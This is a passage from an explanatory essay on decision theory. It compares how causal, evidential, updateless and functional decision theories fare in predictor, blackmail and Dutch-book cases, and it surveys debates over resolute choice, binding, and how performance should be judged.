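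In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer observes nothing before he chooses, so the sum has only one term and a policy is just an act. An EDT agent values that act correctly, but a CDT agent doesn't, because he treats the seller's forecast as independent of his choice. He makes the same mistake about the lesion in Insurance. Updating on his choice corrects his estimate after he has acted, when he can only use it to make a second trade.

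Choosing earlier can protect an agent that drops part of the expected-utility sum, but it may not help one that misjudges the value of its acts.

### The cases side by side

The amounts below are the same as those used earlier. The predictor is perfect in the mugging and in both kinds of blackmail that threaten damage. "Forecast" means the point at which the predictor predicts what the agent will do.

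| Case | What the agent takes as settled | Who loses | Damage | Predictor needed? | Does a plan made at the start prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, hitchhiker | The full box; being in town | CDT, EDT | Missed gain: $979,010 | Yes | EDT: yes. CDT: only before the forecast |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | CDT, EDT | Missed gain: $4,950 | Yes | EDT: yes. CDT: only before the forecast |
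| Blackmail with a threat | The threat | CDT, EDT | Expected loss: $1,000 | Yes | As above, if she rarely threatens refusers |
| Retro Blackmail | The forecast from old code | CDT | Expected loss: $100 million | Yes | No |
| Termite letter | The letter | EDT | Expected loss: $1,000 × (1 − p) | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial Offer, Tuesday only | The forecast | CDT | Expected loss: 25 cents | Yes | Only before the forecast |
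| Adversarial Offer with Monday's fee | His purchase on Tuesday | CDT | Sure loss: 20 cents | Yes | Yes, but he may then lose 25 cents on average |
| Insurance | Having smoked, or the later bet | CDT | Sure loss: 0.5 | No | Yes, but he may then lose 0.6 on average |
| Three boxes with a swap | The box he asked for | CDT | Expected loss: $60 | Yes | Yes |
| Hitchcock's bets | Her bet at the other waking | CDT halfer | Sure loss: $2 | No | Yes |
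| Coloured rooms | The colour of the room | EDT | Sure loss: $2 | No | Yes |

The blindfold fee doesn't fit these grades, because an EDT agent does better by paying it than by looking, and does worse only than an agent that keeps to a plan.

Every sure loss in the table involves at least two choices. If a single deal loses money in every case and no other choice follows, its expected value is negative whatever the probabilities, so EDT and CDT agents both refuse it. An agent that compares whole plans avoids sure losses for the same reason. If a set of deals loses money in every case, the agent ranks accepting them all below doing nothing.

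Expected losses are different, because an agent can misjudge a plan just as it can misjudge an act. Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer decides on Monday what to do on both days. He thinks buying B2 on Tuesday is worth $1.10, so he declines to pay the 20-cent fee and plans to buy the box. He avoids the sure loss but loses 25 cents on average, 5 cents more than the fee. Planning can hurt the smoker in Insurance in the same way. The buyer would do better to choose his plan before Sunday's forecast. He could then influence what the seller expects, so he would value a purchase at −25 cents and decline.

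People who doubt that anyone could predict an agent well enough can dismiss most of the cases in the table, but not Insurance or Beauty's bets. Insurance needs only a hidden cause of the agent's behaviour, and Beauty's bets need only an agent that faces the same choice more than once without knowing which time it is.

### Updating by the wrong amount

Disputes about Sleeping Beauty aside, the agents in the table revise their beliefs correctly. An agent that revises them by the wrong amount can lose money even when both conditions for costless updating hold. *The Perils of Overreaction* (Von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies an agent who privately sees a signal. Someone then offers her one or more bets, of which she can take at most one. This person starts with the same beliefs as she does and knows how she misreads signals, but not which signal she saw. The agent *overreacts* if her belief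 moves further from her starting point than Bayes' rule allows, and *underreacts* if it doesn't move far enough.

Suppose that a coin has landed, and that a signal reports the result correctly 70% of the time. A common model of such errors, for an agent who starts at one half, replaces the correct probability x with

x^β / (x^β + (1 − x)^β)

If β is 2, the agent thinks heads is about 84% likely after the signal "heads". Someone offers her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 on heads. She buys it only after that signal, when it is worth 70 cents, and loses 10 cents on average each time. The seller can make her loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes.

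If β is 1/2, she underreacts. She thinks heads is about 60% likely after the signal "heads" and 40% likely after "tails". A seller can get her to overpay only after "tails", for example by charging 35 cents for a ticket that is then worth 30. But she would also buy at that price after "heads", when the ticket is worth 70 cents, so she gains 15 cents on average. More generally, in von Beringe and Whitmeyer's model, an agent who only ever underreacts never loses on average, but someone can exploit without limit an agent who overreacts to even one signal. This seller needs less power than the bookmaker in the usual Dutch book against non-Bayesians, because that bookmaker sees the news himself and offers bets both before and after it arrives.

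An agent who ignores the signal completely also counts as underreacting, so she is safe too, but only if she has the right prior. With two possibilities and two signals, an agent who starts from the wrong prior always overreacts to one of the signals. Demski's lizard example shows how badly wrong a prior can be.

This kind of exploitation overlaps with the earlier kind. In Christiano's calculator case, the EDT agent accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1, the same odds an overreacting agent with β = 2 would accept after that reading. The imitating model at the slot machines also overreacts in its beliefs.

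### What each remedy needs

An external commitment changes the agent's options but not how it chooses. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines an agent that can bind itself to any strategy at any point and so go straight to that strategy's outcome. He illustrates the value of this ability with *Satan's Apple*, a puzzle by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, a loss of 10.

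Taking or refusing a single piece never changes whether Eve takes infinitely many, so each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none. A sophisticated Eve can't reason backwards from the last offer, because there isn't one. But if she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

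A commitment needs something to enforce it, and the agent has to make it in time. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a CDT agent about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself would rewrite itself to cooperate, but only before it is copied. Similarly, it would sign a contract to one-box only before the prediction.

In resolute choice, an agent carries out her plan without anything to enforce it. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that nobody could carry out such a plan without a device to hold them to it. According to Wakker, the philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina argue that people can. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes how this might work. When an agent acts on an earlier decision, the decision seems to have authority over her, but she is still in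 rational control of what she does, not controlled by a mechanism that the decision set off.

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose. Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses, and few parents would think her inconsistent, since Benjamin has already had his chance. The example shows that a sensible person can care about a branch that didn't happen. It gives less support to the farmer, because she cares only about money, not fairness.

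Meacham points out that willpower alone won't make an EDT or CDT agent richer. The agent needs no willpower to carry out a plan that its theory favours at every step, and if it carries out a plan that its theory opposes at some step, it is no longer following that theory. Resolute choice is therefore a rival to updateful EDT and CDT and can't be added to them. It is also hard to apply, because each choice may depend on everything that could have happened earlier but didn't. Machina thinks people can ignore events from long ago once their influence has faded.

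A resolute agent needs to have made a plan beforehand, while an agent that selects policies only needs to work out which plan would have been best, so it can pay Nesov's predictor even though it first hears of the game after losing. It also needs a prior to judge plans by, and it needs to know how its policy is related to other people's forecasts. Selecting a policy isn't enough if the agent gets that relation wrong. In MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, an updateless CDT agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects against a twin with the same source code, because on a physical view of causes its policy has no effect on the twin's.

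Functional decision theory treats the two policies as outputs of the same algorithm, so it cooperates. But nobody can yet say how an agent would learn from observation what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes a related problem. A predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so the theory apparently recommends taking both boxes. Updateless EDT avoids these difficulties because it needs only records of how agents with each policy have fared. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory.

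Another approach keeps CDT as it is and changes what the agent believes about whether it might be a simulation. This can't replace planning in general. Cooper and colleagues construct a simple problem in which no theory of such beliefs, of the kind they consider, leads a CDT agent to the policy that was best at the start.

### Whether a loss shows a mistake

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame Eve for losing Eden, because they think rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this inability is not a defect in their rationality. Meacham generalizes this into the *Binding Principle*, on which a theory's counterintuitive result doesn't count against it if the result arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that we should reject the principle. Even someone who accepts it can't use it to excuse every loss in the table. Once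 the seller has made her forecast, a CDT agent who could bind himself to anything would still buy a box, and in Retro Blackmail a CDT agent turns down a commitment that is available to him.

Causalists can also reply, as early CDT defenders Allan Gibbard and William Harper did, that predictors reward irrationality. Meacham considers this reply consistent but not very satisfying. The reply also fits cases where the agent misses a gain better than cases where the agent pays, since the termite blackmailer gives nothing to people who refuse her.

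MacAskill objects to updateless choice more directly. Under the principle he proposes, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent that knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. In his case *Bomb*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. She would have left Left empty if she had expected the agent to take it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so it has no reputation to protect.

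Functional decision theory tells the agent to take Left. Before the forecast, a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right is almost certain to cost $100. Left is the better policy unless the agent would give up more than

$100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

to avoid that death. MacAskill considers the recommendation far worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends. A defender can answer that the agent will almost never find itself in this position, but that doesn't help the one that does.

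*Guaranteed Payoffs* rules out choosing to burn to death, but it also requires the farmer to keep her $30 and the hitchhiker to keep her $1,000, since both know exactly what paying would cost them. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because of the lift she has already had must reject the principle as stated and find another reason for taking Right.

MacAskill thinks both sides need to say what they are evaluating. We can use a theory to assess acts, rules, characters or decision procedures, and these assessments may differ. A chess player wins by giving checkmate, but plays better by following rules about openings and rooks than by thinking only of checkmate. Similarly, the best disposition for the farmer may be to pay, even if her best act this evening is to keep the money. He therefore finds it unclear what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say their theory gets the most utility.

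Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, similarly complains that writers across the field often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring how well a population would do if someone made everyone follow the theory, for example through education. This standard is clear, but in problems with predictors the result may depend on timing. Teaching people to take one box would make them rich if the lessons came before the predictor examined them, but would cost them $1,000 each if the lessons came afterwards.

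Demski reports Daniel Herrmann's view that the two sides may not disagree, because updateful theories identify the best act and updateless ones the best policy. Demski rejects this view. He argues that a description of an agent's beliefs and options at one moment doesn't settle whether an agent of that kind could ever be in that position. He would define a decision problem as a rule that takes an agent's whole way of choosing, applies it wherever necessary, and returns a result. One can then check whether the beliefs the problem gives the agent match what happens to such agents. The smoking lesion fails this check for CDT, because if everyone follows CDT and smokes, smoking can't be a sign of the lesion.

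Any agent can face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and agents that would leave the $1,000 do better on average. Demski admits that this depends on how strict the check is. If the predictor may consider what the agent would do if it saw a full box, even when it never sees one, updateless agents do better. If the agent must always know that it might exist only in someone's imagination, updateful agents can choose well too. Demski prefers the first version of the check because it covers more problems, but he concedes that it favours a theory that needs a prior, which EDT and CDT don't need.

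Demski's other argument concerns what makes something a single agent. He thinks an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose, as an animal's heart and teeth do, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. One test he suggests is whether some other way of choosing would be better from the standpoint of some of the agent's decisions and worse from the standpoint of none. Like Schwarz's objection, this counts against Gallow's comparison of earlier and later selves to people sharing a pasture.

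One way to apply this test is to compare the outcomes in each possible world. The agent in Insurance would be 0.5 better off refusing both the cigarette and the bet, whether or not he has the lesion, so his choices work against each other whichever of these worlds he cares about. The termite payer also fails, since refusing is just as good if there are termites and $1,000 better if there aren't. Paying Nesov's predictor is better if the coin landed heads but worse if it landed tails. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse to pay if it cares only about the world it is actually in. The buyer who faces only Tuesday's offer makes a single choice, so there is no conflict under this test. If he is wrong to buy the box, it is because he misjudges its value.
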